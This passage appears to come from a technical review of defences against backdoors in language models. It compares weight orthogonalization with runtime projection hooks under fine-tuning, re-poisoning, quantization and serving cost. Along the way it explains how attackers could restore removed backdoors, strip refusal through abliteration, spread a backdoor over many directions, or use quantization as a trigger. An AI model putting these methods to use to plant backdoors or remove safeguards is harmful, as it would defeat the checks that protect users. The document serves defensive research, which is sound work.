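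The brevity edit held up better. It cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61, and the average was 69 after supervised fine-tuning and 59 after RLHF. Mean preservation was 0.73 and 1.03, respectively, but the supervised results varied widely by model. The three Llama models kept the whole effect, SOLAR lost all of it, and Qwen scored 0.29, although its answers grew by only about 10 tokens.

Glass and colleagues attribute the pattern to how strongly the training data opposes each edit. They estimate that about 0.1% of the 262,144 supervised examples were refusals, which would be about 260 direct demonstrations of the behaviour that the edit had removed. Far fewer examples contradicted brevity. The RLHF data contained a similar share of harmful requests, but that training used only the prompts, so the model was not trained on the refusals in the data. The reward model gave harmful answers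 low scores, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces, and a model that refuses 1% of harmful requests produces few refusals to strengthen.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because Glass and colleagues did not vary the share of refusals. SOLAR's loss of brevity also suggests that direct counterexamples aren't always necessary.

The results also do not show that RLHF preserves weight edits better than supervised fine-tuning does. The two setups used different data, and supervised fine-tuning ran for 1,024 steps, compared with about 420 for RLHF, at a learning rate ten times as high. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing them.

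### Behaviour can return while the edit stays

The obvious explanation for the recovery is that training put the old weights back. To check, Glass and colleagues measured how much each writer wrote along the edited direction before the edit, after it, and after further training. Their vector recovery ratio is

ρ = (‖rᵀW_trained‖ − ‖rᵀW_edited‖) / (‖rᵀW_before‖ − ‖rᵀW_edited‖)

The vector rᵀW has one entry for each input to the matrix W, giving how strongly that input makes W write along r. In the earlier numerical example, it was (3, 0.4). ρ is 1 if training restores this vector's full length and 0 if it restores none of it.

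Training restored an average of about 0.4% of the edit across all 20 runs. Even in the refusal models after supervised fine-tuning, where most of the behaviour had returned, it restored an average of 1.0% and at most 1.9%. The fraction restored did not correlate significantly with how much of the behaviour returned.

Training changed the matrices' output along r about 2.9 times as much as their output along random directions, but the changes were not very similar to what the edit had removed. In the six runs with complete orthogonalization, the cosine similarity between rᵀU and the original rᵀW averaged 0.071, where 1 would mean that training was restoring exactly the old pattern.

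We can use the original pattern (3, 0.4) to illustrate a low cosine. If training adds (0.03, 0.004), the cosine is 1 and the matrix has regained 1% of what it lost. If training instead adds (−0.004, 0.03), the change is just as large but the cosine is 0, because the matrix writes along r again in response to different inputs.

Glass and colleagues conclude that training left the edit in place and that the behaviour returned through other pathways. Their measurements show that training did not reverse the edit, but it is less clear whether the recovered behaviour avoids r, because a small change to the weights can restore much of the signal on particular inputs.

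Suppose the input to the matrix on a harmful prompt is t = (1, −7). The original matrix writes 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 along r, and the edited one writes nothing. If training then changes rᵀW from zero to (0.004, −0.028), the matrix again writes 0.004 + 0.196 = 0.2 along r on this prompt, even though ρ is only about 0.9% and the cosine is about 0.01.

The example uses made-up numbers to show a real mechanism. A gradient step changes a matrix in proportion to the inputs the matrix receives during training, so whatever the step adds along r responds most strongly to similar inputs. In a real model, t has thousands of entries, and much of rᵀW may be unrelated to refusal.

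Attaching a hook for the old direction to the fine-tuned model would show whether the behaviour returned through r. If refusal falls again, it did, and a hook would have kept suppressing the behaviour where the weight edit failed. If refusal stays high, the behaviour depends on other directions and both methods would have failed. Glass and colleagues did not run this test. They suspect that the old direction no longer controls the behaviour, but they still recommend hooks where possible, because a defender can estimate a new direction after each round of training.

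### From refusal to backdoors

Refusal is probably easier to bring back than most backdoors. The models had already learned it in their original safety training, and ordinary instruction data contains further examples of refusal. By contrast, fine-tuning on a company's documents is unlikely to reward answers that contain a fake API key. An edit against the API-key backdoor should therefore survive ordinary fine-tuning better than the refusal edit did.

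This is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. SOLAR lost its brevity edit without much training against brevity. The pirate-talk models described earlier regained their backdoor through training that wasn't meant to restore it.

The effect of later fine-tuning also depends on the planted behaviour. A backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests is the closest to the case that Glass and colleagues studied, because ordinary data contains refusals. Those refusals respond to harmful requests, but they could still strengthen mechanisms that the backdoor also uses. If the backdoor instead makes the model answer harmful requests, the same data would help the defender.

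Ordinary training could also remove what remains of a backdoor after a weight edit. The edits by Kim and colleagues left some backdoors firing occasionally, and clean fine-tuning greatly weakened the credentials-stealing backdoors described in the first section. Nobody has measured whether training an edited model weakens the backdoor further or restores it.

### Re-poisoning a cleaned model

Re-poisoning, which means training a cleaned model on triggered examples again, would reward the model for relearning the backdoor, as ordinary data does not. Any model can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned data, so the useful comparison is between the amount a cleaned model needs and the amount needed by a model that never had the backdoor.

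Yang and colleagues tested how later fine-tuning on poisoned data affects models cleaned with OrthoPurify. They planted one of two backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, applied a defence, and then continued training on 10 to 500 poisoned samples. The undefended model and the models cleaned by two pruning methods reached a high attack success rate with as few as 50 samples. The rate rose substantially more slowly in the models cleaned with OrthoPurify.

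One of the pruning methods, CLP, is a weak comparison because it had left both backdoors working more than half the time. Fine-Pruning is more informative because it had almost stopped both backdoors while leaving most of the energy along the hijacked directions in place. Both backdoors came back quickly during later fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues conclude that OrthoPurify makes an attacker rebuild the backdoor from scratch. To establish that, they would have needed to poison a model that had never had the backdoor and show that it learned the backdoor at least as quickly as the purified model. The largest number of poisoned examples they tested also favors the attacker, since the original attacks used only about 300.

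The result may not carry over to weight orthogonalization, which limits what the matrices that write to the residual stream can output but not what they respond to. Re-poisoning may take less data if the model can reuse its old trigger detector and only has to learn a new output.

An earlier warning about this came from research on image classifiers. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took classifiers that had been cleaned of backdoors and retrained them for five epochs on 1,000 images. These included a few poisoned images, less than 1% of the number used in the original attack. If the original attack had poisoned 5% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, that would be fewer than 25 images.

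All the practical defences tested failed when the cleaned models were retrained. For two of the best, the attack success rate recovered by an average of about 82% and 85%. The rate stayed low in models that had never been backdoored but were given the same retraining, so the cleaned models must have retained something of the backdoor.

The exception was a method that Min and colleagues call exact purification, which trains the model on images with the real trigger and their correct labels. Models trained this way kept a low attack success rate after the retraining. Min and colleagues consider the method impractical because it requires knowing the trigger, but a defender who estimates a backdoor direction from triggered prompts already knows it. That defender could orthogonalize the weights and then train the model on triggered prompts with good answers. Kim and colleagues compared that kind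 of training with NEEDLE but did not test the two together.

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each cleaned model with those of its backdoored original:

W(α) = (1 − α)W_cleaned + αW_backdoored

They found that exact purification had moved the model further from the region on this line where the backdoor works. For weight orthogonalization, the formula becomes

W(α) = W − (1 − α)r(rᵀW)

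which is the partial-strength edit from earlier, with strength 1 − α. A defender can therefore check the margin without any training, by saving the edit at 90% strength, then 80%, and so on, and measuring the attack success rate each time. If the backdoor already works at 90%, the full edit has little to spare. This would be only a rough guide, since Glass and colleagues found that training does not go straight back along this line.

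Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without changing the cleaned model's weights. They trained a small network to add faint patterns to images so that the cleaned model gave the same outputs as a re-poisoned copy. An attacker can't make such small, continuous changes to a text prompt, so it is unclear whether this would work on a language model.

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can also freeze the edited matrices. This preserves the edit exactly, but the behaviour may still return through the weights that remain trainable.

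Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested a stronger version of this on refusal. They had found that a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B refused again when they restored its original activations at around layer 15, so they froze every weight in the first 18 of its 32 layers. Training only the later layers on 100 harmful examples still cut refusal from over 90% to 1% or less. Making the model refuse again then required restoring activations at layer 27 or 28.

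Freezing preserved refusal with ten harmful examples but not with 25. When harmful examples made up 5% of an otherwise ordinary training set, refusal stayed between 74% and 92%, but at 15% it fell to between 8% and 14%. If backdoors behave similarly, freezing could protect a customer whose data contains a few poisoned examples by accident, but could not stop an attacker who can add more.

### Whether an old direction still fits

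A steering hook still runs after fine-tuning, but it uses a direction computed from the model before fine-tuning. If the backdoor behaviour now depends on a different direction, the hook will keep removing the old one, which no longer affects the behaviour.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores activations along one direction, to separate harmful from harmless prompts in the original model. They then applied it unchanged to models that had stopped refusing after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Across six models and several layers, the probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, was between 0.750 and 0.995. Guessing would give 0.5.

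The old direction therefore still ranked the prompts well, but fine-tuning had shifted all their scores together, so accuracy with the original threshold was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 tests. Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts fixed many cases but not all, and accuracy then ranged from 45% to 97%.

Later fine-tuning should therefore affect each type of hook differently. A gated hook that intervenes above a fixed score could start firing on every input or on none. A hook that resets the component along r to its normal value could use an outdated value. Plain runtime projection has no threshold or constant to become outdated, but it may do more damage if ordinary prompts have a large component along r after fine-tuning. In principle, all three can be recalibrated on prompts without the trigger.

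A high AUROC doesn't show that a hook would still work. These models still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but answered the harmful ones. Lee and colleagues also found that models with no safety training separated the prompts almost as well. A direction can still indicate that a trigger is present after the backdoor has stopped depending on that direction.

Estimating a new direction after each round of training works only if one direction still captures the behaviour, and training can change that. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models to give long refusals that start with a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain why. They estimated new directions in the fine-tuned models and orthogonalized the weights to whichever one reduced refusal most while keeping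 the text coherent.

| Model | Ordinary refusals, after edit | Long refusals, after edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

Before the edit, all of these models refused at least 93% of the harmful prompts. Abu Shairah and colleagues think that the longer answers spread refusal over many directions, so removing one is no longer enough to suppress it. The edit also harmed the models' general abilities more than it harmed those of the ordinary versions, which fits that explanation.

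The scoring may exaggerate the result because the judge model labelled each response safe or unsafe. A model that no longer refused but gave a harmless overview could count as having refused.

Still, the experiment suggests that an attacker might defeat both methods by training a backdoor with long and varied responses instead of one fixed piece of text. This might spread the backdoor over more directions than a single projection can remove, even if the defender estimated r recently.

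### Training with the direction removed

A hook can also be active during fine-tuning, and this changes what the model learns. Let g be the gradient of the training error with respect to the stream after a write. Without a hook, the gradient for the writer W is gtᵀ. With a runtime projection after the write, it becomes

(g − r(rᵀg))tᵀ

which has no component along r. The hook removes anything the matrix writes along r, so writing more or less of it makes no difference to the error.

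With plain gradient descent, rᵀW therefore stays exactly the same. Adam and similar optimizers, which most people use, rescale each entry of the gradient separately, so they can cause some change in W along r. This change has no effect while the hook is on, and the defender can remove it afterwards by orthogonalizing again.

Training a backdoored model with the hook on and its weights unedited leaves the backdoor's writes along r uncorrected, so the backdoor may still be there when the hook is removed. If the defender orthogonalizes the weights first and then trains with the hook on, rᵀW stays at zero and the finished model needs no hook. Combining the two methods works better here than using either alone, although the backdoor can still re-form along another direction during training.

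If the hook is instead off during fine-tuning and switched on for deployment, the model may learn to use r for its new task, and the hook would then remove part of what it learned. The deployer would have to test ordinary performance again with the hook attached.

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes chosen directions from a model's activations during training but not afterwards. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* uses it to stop backdoors from forming while a model trains on poisoned data. The directions come from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, each with its own direction. To choose which directions to remove, the researchers compared clean and backdoored copies of Qwen3-8B and kept five features that shifted strongly for at least two of three known backdoors.

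| Backdoor in Qwen3-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | Directions removed during training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after a trigger | 95% | 3% |
| Fixed threatening message | 100% | 0% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 89% | 2% |
| Wrong sentiment label | 100% | 9% |

The last two rows are the most informative because those backdoors were not used to choose the features. So a defender may be able to block some backdoors in advance without knowing the trigger or even the planted behaviour. Surprisingly, the model did not learn the backdoors through other directions, though it could have. This may be because training was limited to a single pass over the data and a small adapter.

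The method was less reliable elsewhere. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, and in Gemma-3-4B the unsafe-advice backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%. The Gemma runs with the directions removed used a tenth of the usual learning rate. Unless the ordinary runs used the same rate, this difference alone might explain the drop.

General knowledge scores were about the same with and without the intervention. But the two largest Qwen models scored around 25% in both cases. Guessing would give the same score on this four-option multiple-choice test, so it can't show whether the intervention did any damage to those models.

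Suppressing the five shared features at runtime also failed to reliably stop a backdoor that the model had generalised from indirect examples. Its training data linked the year 2027 to Israeli subjects, and it then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. Two features specific to Hebrew text and Israel controlled this behaviour, so a defender who had prepared only the shared directions would have removed the wrong ones throughout training.

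## What quantization does to each method

Many people who run open models on their own hardware first shrink them by quantization, rounding the weights to a small set of values. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from 16 GB to a little over 4 GB. A runtime hook acts on activations, so rounding the weights leaves the hook itself intact. Weight orthogonalization consists of many small changes to the weights, which rounding might erase.

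### Codes and scales

A typical quantizer divides the weights into blocks. It stores one scale for each block and a short code for each weight, which counts steps of the size that the scale sets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the simplest rule as

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits and Δ is the step. If the largest weight in a block is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. The 4-bit version therefore turns every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 into zero.

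Other formats space their levels unevenly. NF4, a common 4-bit format, places its 16 levels to suit weights that follow a bell curve. FP8, an 8-bit format, has fine steps near zero and coarser ones for larger weights.

A defender can orthogonalize the 16-bit weights and then quantize the result. If the developer released only a quantized model, the defender has to edit weights that have already been rounded to the quantizer's levels, which is much harder. A steering hook requires neither kind of edit, because it can run on the quantized model as it is.

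### Why rounding undoes unlearning

The main reason for concern is research on unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular texts. Zhang and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to models that had memorised either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then rounded the weights. With the methods designed to also preserve the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

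One method, for instance, cut the model's score for reproducing the novels word for word from 99.8 to 13.0. After 4-bit rounding, the score rose to 75.6, which is 89% of the original model's score after the same rounding. A model retrained without the novels scored 14.3 before rounding and 13.6 after, so rounding doesn't create the memorization by itself. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. GPTQ and AWQ, two more elaborate 4-bit quantizers, did about as badly as simple rounding.

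Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the size of the changes. Unlearning uses small training steps to avoid damaging the model, so most weights barely move. A change to a weight vanishes exactly when

round(w′ / Δ) = round(w / Δ)

as Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, put it. If this holds for nearly all the weights, the quantized unlearned model is almost the same as the quantized original.

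In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured how much unlearning changed the weights of one 7-billion-parameter model. The weights changed by 0.00003 on average, and 83% didn't change at all. After 4-bit quantization, over 99.9% of the codes matched the original model's. That figure depends on an unusually coarse step of 0.268, because they set the step from the full range of the weights. With a more realistic step of 0.01, about 99.7% of the codes would still match.

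A change smaller than half a step can survive rounding, depending on where the weight starts. Suppose the step is 0.01 and an edit adds 0.0003. A weight of 0.0030 rounds to zero both before and after the edit. A weight of 0.0049 rounds to zero before the edit, but the edit raises it to 0.0052, which rounds to 0.01, so a change of 0.0003 becomes a change of 0.01. If the weights are spread evenly between the levels, about 3% of them cross a boundary. Moving 3% of the weights by 0.01 gives an average change of 0.0003, the same as the original edit.

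Rounding removes a small change from most weights and exaggerates it in a few, so the change survives on average. The share of matching codes therefore can't fully explain why unlearning fails.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, found the same kind of failure, with retained knowledge of the news articles rising from about 13% to 54% at 4 bits, but they explain it differently. They treat rounding as a disturbance to all the weights at once. Their plots show that forgetting holds only in a narrow region around the unlearned weights, while the model's other knowledge tolerates much larger disturbances. On this account, rounding can undo the forgetting by pushing the model out of that region, even if it doesn't reverse the edit.

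Several groups have tried to preserve unlearning after rounding. Wang and colleagues simulate rounding errors during training and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. In one comparison, rounding raised the score for word-for-word memory from 14.1 to 33.8. With their method, the score after rounding was 22.2. Mishra and Mehreen propose a hinge loss that pushes the model's outputs further from the original, but it helped less. On the news articles, the 4-bit score was 24.4 without it and between 24.2 and 37.0 with it, depending on the settings.

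Other repairs concentrate the weight change. Ranjan and colleagues update only a few layers. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues train low-rank adapters, which allow larger training steps, and merge them into the weights before rounding (*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, 2026). In one 4-bit test on the novels, this moved a privacy-leakage score from −25.7 to −5.9 (zero is ideal), while the model's memory of the text stayed near zero. Orthogonalization is a rank-one change, so it is even more concentrated.

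### A rank-one edit at 4 bits

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a particular model. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 entries, a typical weight is 0.02 in size, and the 4-bit step is 0.01. The direction r has length one, so its typical entry is 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Each entry of rᵀW is typically 0.02, because r combines 4,096 weights of that size without changing the typical size of the result. Orthogonalization subtracts r(rᵀW), so it changes each weight by about

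0.016 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0003

Only about 3% of the codes change, which makes it look as if rounding had undone 97% of the edit. But what matters is how much the rounded matrix still writes along r. Let E be the matrix of rounding errors, so that Q(W′) = W′ + E. Since rᵀW′ = 0,

rᵀQ(W′) = rᵀE

Each error lies between −0.005 and 0.005. If the errors are spread evenly, their standard deviation is 0.01/√12, or about 0.003. Projecting the errors onto r gives entries of about the same size. The matrix originally wrote 0.02 along r for each input, and it now writes about 0.003. This remainder is the leakage, which here is about one seventh of the original.

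The effect on behaviour should be smaller than one seventh, because the leakage is noise. It doesn't follow the pattern of inputs that made the original matrix write along r, so there is no particular reason to expect it to respond to the trigger. The noise from different matrices also partly cancels. If 64 matrices each contributed the same amount along r, and each leaked a seventh of that amount with a random sign, the leaks would typically add up to about 2% of the original total. Quantization adds the same noise to every other direction, and quantized models generally still work well.

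By the same estimate, unlearning is much more vulnerable to quantization. The average change that Mishra and Mehreen measured was a tenth as large. Even if all of it lay along one output direction, it would be only a few thousandths in that direction, about the same as the rounding noise.

The calculation assumes that the rounding errors are independent of each other and of r. GPTQ adjusts some weights to make up for errors in others, so its errors aren't independent. The calculation also assumes that r has many entries of similar size and that the step size is the same for all weights, whereas real quantizers use a different step size for each block. Most importantly, it assumes that the original weights are spread evenly between the quantization levels.

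The closest experiment comes from *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces an unlearning method based on an activation direction. The method computes the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts about the material to be forgotten and on prompts it declines to answer. It then trains the MLP-output matrices in a few layers to add that difference whenever a prompt concerns the material to be forgotten. The table shows how closely the models' answers matched the answers they were meant to forget, on a scale from 0 to 1.

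| Model | Before rounding | After 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.007 | 0.167 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.012 | 0.000 |

Rounding to 8 bits recovered nothing useful. Only Llama recovered anything at 4 bits, and Shen and colleagues say its answers about the forgotten material were still unusable. They had expected this result because their method changes a few matrices heavily rather than many slightly. The result suggests that a concentrated edit can survive 4-bit rounding, but it doesn't test orthogonalization, because the method adds a direction and depends on training.

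### Editing weights that are already rounded

The edit is less likely to survive if the defender starts from a quantized file, because every weight already sits exactly on a level. With a step of 0.01, an edit might turn 0.02 into 0.0197, which rounds back to 0.02. Almost no weight moves far enough to cross a rounding boundary, so the few large jumps that preserved the edit in the previous calculation don't happen. If the scales stay the same, the defender saves almost exactly the original file, even though the edit worked in memory.

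Shi and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with GLM-5.3-Flash, whose developer released most of its weights in FP8. A defender can't project the stored codes directly, because the value each code represents depends on its block's scale. A code of 3 might stand for 0.03 in one block and 0.06 in the next. Shi and colleagues therefore converted each matrix to ordinary numbers, removed the refusal direction, rounded the result and saved new codes and scales. Rounding with a different scale from the one saved in the file adds avoidable error.

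After one pass, a substantial part of the direction remained. Repeating the projection and rounding reduced it, as each cycle removed some of the error left by the last. The table shows the leakage and overall weight change for one attention-output matrix, and the refusal rate of the whole model after editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

| Version | Leakage | Change in weights | Refusal rate |
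|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks, no rounding of the edit | – | – | 3.1% |
| Saved after 8 cycles | 13.4% | 2.15% | 18.8% |
| Saved after 32 cycles | 5.2% | 2.79% | 9.4% |

Based on the hooks, the refusal rate should have been 3.1%, but the first saved model refused six times as often. Increasing the number of cycles from 8 to 32 closed about half of the gap but changed the weights more. Shi and colleagues stopped at 32 because further cycles reduced the leakage only slowly. In the edited model, leakage was still 14.9% in the worst FP8 matrix, compared with 2.4% in the worst matrix in BF16, a 16-bit format.

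These refusal rates seem to come from only 64 prompts, which would make them 2, 12 and 6 refusals. With so few prompts, the improvement from 8 to 32 cycles could easily be chance. The gap between the hooks and the 8-cycle model is less likely to be chance.

FP8 is much finer than a 4-bit format, so evenly spread errors should have caused less leakage than this. Plausibly, the leakage was higher because the weights were already at FP8 values before the edit. Near a weight of 0.02, FP8 steps are about 0.002, so a change of 0.0003 rounds back to the original value. Near 0.003, the steps are only about 0.0003, so the same change often survives rounding. Rounding would then preserve the edit in the small weights but undo it in the large ones. The remaining component along r would be part of the original pattern instead of noise, so the leaks from different matrices would add up instead of cancelling.

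A test on attention alone showed almost no gap, with refusal at 81.2% using hooks and 82.8% in the saved model. This is weak evidence about FP8, because 34 of the 45 matrices were in BF16 and leaked only about 1%. A defender who tested only attention would have missed the problem.

If a 16-bit version of the model exists, the defender should therefore edit that version and quantize it afterwards. Otherwise, the defender can save the edited matrices at 16 bits, which makes the file larger, or steer the model at runtime with a hook.

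### What a hook avoids

A hook on a quantized model computes x − r(rᵀx) from activations, which most deployments keep at 16 bits even with 4-bit weights. It therefore removes whatever the rounded weights write along r, including rounding noise. If the defender places the hook after every write, leakage from the weights is negligible.

Rounding the weights can still change which direction the defender should remove. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) estimated steering vectors for sentiment and answer length separately at each precision, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The 16-bit vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 8-bit vectors and 0.945 to 0.990 with the NF4 vectors, where Llama had the lowest values.

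If the hook removes r but the quantized model uses a direction whose cosine with r is c, a fraction 1 − c² of the component along the model's own direction remains. This is about 2% when c is 0.99 and 11% when c is 0.945, so even a small angle can leave a noticeable amount. Weight orthogonalization has the same problem if the defender estimates r before quantizing. A hook makes this easy to fix, because the defender can estimate r again on the quantized model and replace one vector.

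Bhandari and Wade didn't test a 16-bit vector in a quantized model. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) did this for toxicity in two models of about 2 billion parameters, using a more elaborate form of steering that moves each activation according to which clusters of examples it resembles. When the models were quantized to NF4, steering fitted at full precision didn't leave significantly more toxicity than steering refitted on the quantized model. The results rule out an increase larger than 14% of the toxicity that ordinary steering leaves. Both studies used additive steering, so applying their results to runtime projection is an inference.

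Additive steering also requires choosing a strength. To get half of the maximum effect on sentiment (or somewhat less in some runs) in quantized models, Bhandari and Wade needed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the strength used at 16-bit precision, with no consistent pattern. Full runtime projection doesn't need this adjustment.

Quantization can also do more damage than the intervention. Quantizing Mistral-7B to NF4 lowered its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering. A defender who compared a hooked 4-bit model with the original 16-bit one would wrongly blame the hook for that loss.

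### Backdoors after quantization

Nobody appears to have published results from orthogonalizing a language model against a backdoor direction and then quantizing it. The available evidence concerns backdoors that have not been removed and backdoors that quantization itself activates.

Rounding alone does not protect a model from backdoors. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), ordinary backdoors kept an attack success rate above 90% in every format tested, and above 99% at 8 bits. The study also reports that all five defences failed at 8 bits, but four had already failed at full precision. Only Neural Cleanse stopped working because of quantization.

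An attacker can use quantization as the trigger by training a model that behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves once quantized. Seo, Park and Park (2026) tested a repair for such models in *ReQOR*. One attack made Qwen2.5-3B comply with 88% of harmful requests after quantization, up from 15% at full precision. A defender who looked for a backdoor direction in the full-precision model could easily miss this, since the behaviour hardly shows there.

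The repair runs the same inputs through the full-precision and quantized versions of each matrix and finds the directions in which their outputs differ most. A small adapter stored beside the quantized weights then restores the full-precision output along those directions. The repair needs only ordinary prompts. With 32 directions per matrix, it cut compliance in the Qwen example to 2% and increased the model's memory use by about 3%.

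The same construction could protect an orthogonalized model from leakage, although nobody appears to have tried it. Let W_q be the rounded version of an edited writer W′. Restoring the edited matrix's output along r alone gives

W_q t + r rᵀ(W′ − W_q)t = W_q t − r(rᵀW_q t)

because rᵀW′ = 0. The right-hand side is a runtime projection of the rounded writer's output. A rank-one adapter beside each quantized writer would therefore remove the leakage as a hook does, but the correction would travel with the model files. It would work only if the defender kept the adapter at higher precision and didn't merge it into the rounded weights, where the rounding problem would return.

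An experimenter could also test this directly on the twelve backdoored models from Kim and colleagues by rounding each edited model to 8 and 4 bits, then measuring its attack success rate and the leakage in every edited writer. The unedited backdoored models would need the same rounding as a control, since rounding alone might weaken a backdoor. The experiment should also measure refusal of harmful requests, because rounding could disturb NEEDLE's small corrections to the MLP weights even if the backdoor stayed suppressed.

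## Computing cost and deployment

A runtime projection needs very little arithmetic. For a residual stream of width d, the dot product rᵀx takes about 2d operations (d multiplications and almost as many additions). Multiplying r by the result and subtracting it from x takes another 2d. A typical model with 8 billion weights has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, so it writes to the stream 65 times per token, and a full set of hooks needs

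4 × 4,096 × 65 ≈ 1.06 million operations per token

The model itself needs about two operations per weight, or 16 billion per token, so the hooks add less than 0.01%.

Weight orthogonalization adds no computation per token, because the edited matrices have the same shape as the originals. The edit takes about four operations per entry of each matrix that writes to the residual stream. Even if those matrices held all 8 billion weights, the edit would take about 32 billion operations, as many as the model needs for two tokens. Reading and saving the model file takes much longer.

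### Why hooks cost more than their arithmetic

A graphics processor (GPU) often spends more time moving numbers to and from memory than calculating with them. At 16 bits per number, each hook reads and writes about 16 kilobytes per token, or roughly 1 megabyte over 65 sites. On a server generating text for 256 requests at once, the hooks move about 270 megabytes for each round of tokens. The server also reads the model's 16 gigabytes of weights once per round, so the hooks add a little under 2% to that traffic.

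Starting each operation on a GPU also takes time, because the main processor has to launch a small program called a kernel. A simple projection hook uses three kernels, for the dot product, the scaling and the subtraction, so 65 hooks add 195 launches per token. At 5 microseconds each, a figure chosen for illustration, these launches would take about a millisecond. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100 GPU took about 15 milliseconds per token, of which 3 were launch overhead. On the slower L4, removing that overhead made the model less than 3% faster.

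Serving software avoids most of this overhead by recording the sequence of kernels once, in what Nvidia calls a CUDA graph, and replaying it with a single launch. Generating text involves many short kernels, so turning CUDA graphs off noticeably slows a model down, as *Foundry* (2026) points out. An ordinary Python hook can force the server to turn them off, and the server must then launch every kernel in the model separately, not just the hook's own.

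### Measured slowdowns

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, has no built-in way to modify activations, but several add-ons provide one. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, build the intervention into the CUDA graph. They tested nine interpretability tools, some of which only read activations, on models of up to 123 billion parameters. Throughput fell by an average of 1.84%.

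Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, timed their own add-on on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They added vectors of zeros at every layer, which affected the speed but not the text. The table converts their throughput figures into extra time per token.

| Measured by | Tool and setting | Layers steered | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues | OrigaMI | 1 | 1.2% |
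| Xu and colleagues | EasySteer, many requests, long answers | 28 | 7% |
| Xu and colleagues | EasySteer, many requests, short answers | 28 | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues | EasySteer, one request, short answer | 28 | 27% |
| Blum and colleagues | NNsight | 1 | 154% |
| Blum and colleagues | TransformerLens | 1 | 443% |

The rows come from different models and GPUs, so they can't be used to rank the tools. Blum and colleagues found that EasySteer was about as fast as OrigaMI when EasySteer's steering ran inside the graph. For more complex interventions, EasySteer had to split the graph and run Python code between the pieces, which cut throughput by up to 39%.

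NNsight and TransformerLens are research tools, and part of their slowdown probably comes from the underlying software rather than the hook. According to *vLLM-Lens*, which describes another vLLM add-on, the Hugging Face Transformers library that many such tools use is roughly ten times slower than vLLM. Ko and Chen (2026) show a similar gap in *vLLM.hook*, where the same task took 2.67 seconds in vLLM without steering, 2.71 seconds with it, and 25.1 seconds with steering in Transformers. A defender who tests a hook in a research tool therefore learns almost nothing about how much it would slow a production system.

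None of these tests timed a runtime projection at all 65 sites. The closest one timed OrigaMI's version of the refusal-direction method, which intervenes once per layer, after the MLP. It was one of four tools that added at most 8% to the time between tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. Projecting at all 65 sites would mean about twice as many interventions, so it could add more time.

How many queries it takes for a weight edit to save time overall depends on the alternative. Yang and colleagues compared OrthoPurify, which took about 50 seconds to run once, with two defences that inspect every query. Those defences added 50% and 219% to a 1.47-second response, so OrthoPurify saved time overall after 68 and 16 queries respectively. Neither defence was a direction hook. If a hook added 2%, or 29 milliseconds, to the same response, a 50-second edit would save time only after about 1,700 queries.

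### Vectors, checkpoints and adapters

The two methods also differ greatly in what the defender has to distribute. At 16-bit precision, 32 directions of width 4,096 (one per layer) take up

32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes

or about 262 kilobytes. An edited model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, about 61,000 times as much. If the defender revised the directions five times, users would download 1.3 megabytes of vectors or 80 gigabytes of checkpoints.

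A file of vectors also needs to specify where in the model and in which layers to apply each vector, how strongly, and by what operation, because the vectors alone don't determine what the software does with them. In *Shipping a Behaviour Change in 20 Kilobytes*, Suiche describes two mistakes that produce no error message.

The built-in steering in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, adds vectors instead of projecting them out. If it loads a direction r meant for projection, it adds r at every token. With a backdoor direction, this would push ordinary prompts towards the triggered state and could conceivably set off the backdoor without the trigger. Suiche's remedy is to put the label "project" in the file and require software to reject the file if it doesn't recognize the label.

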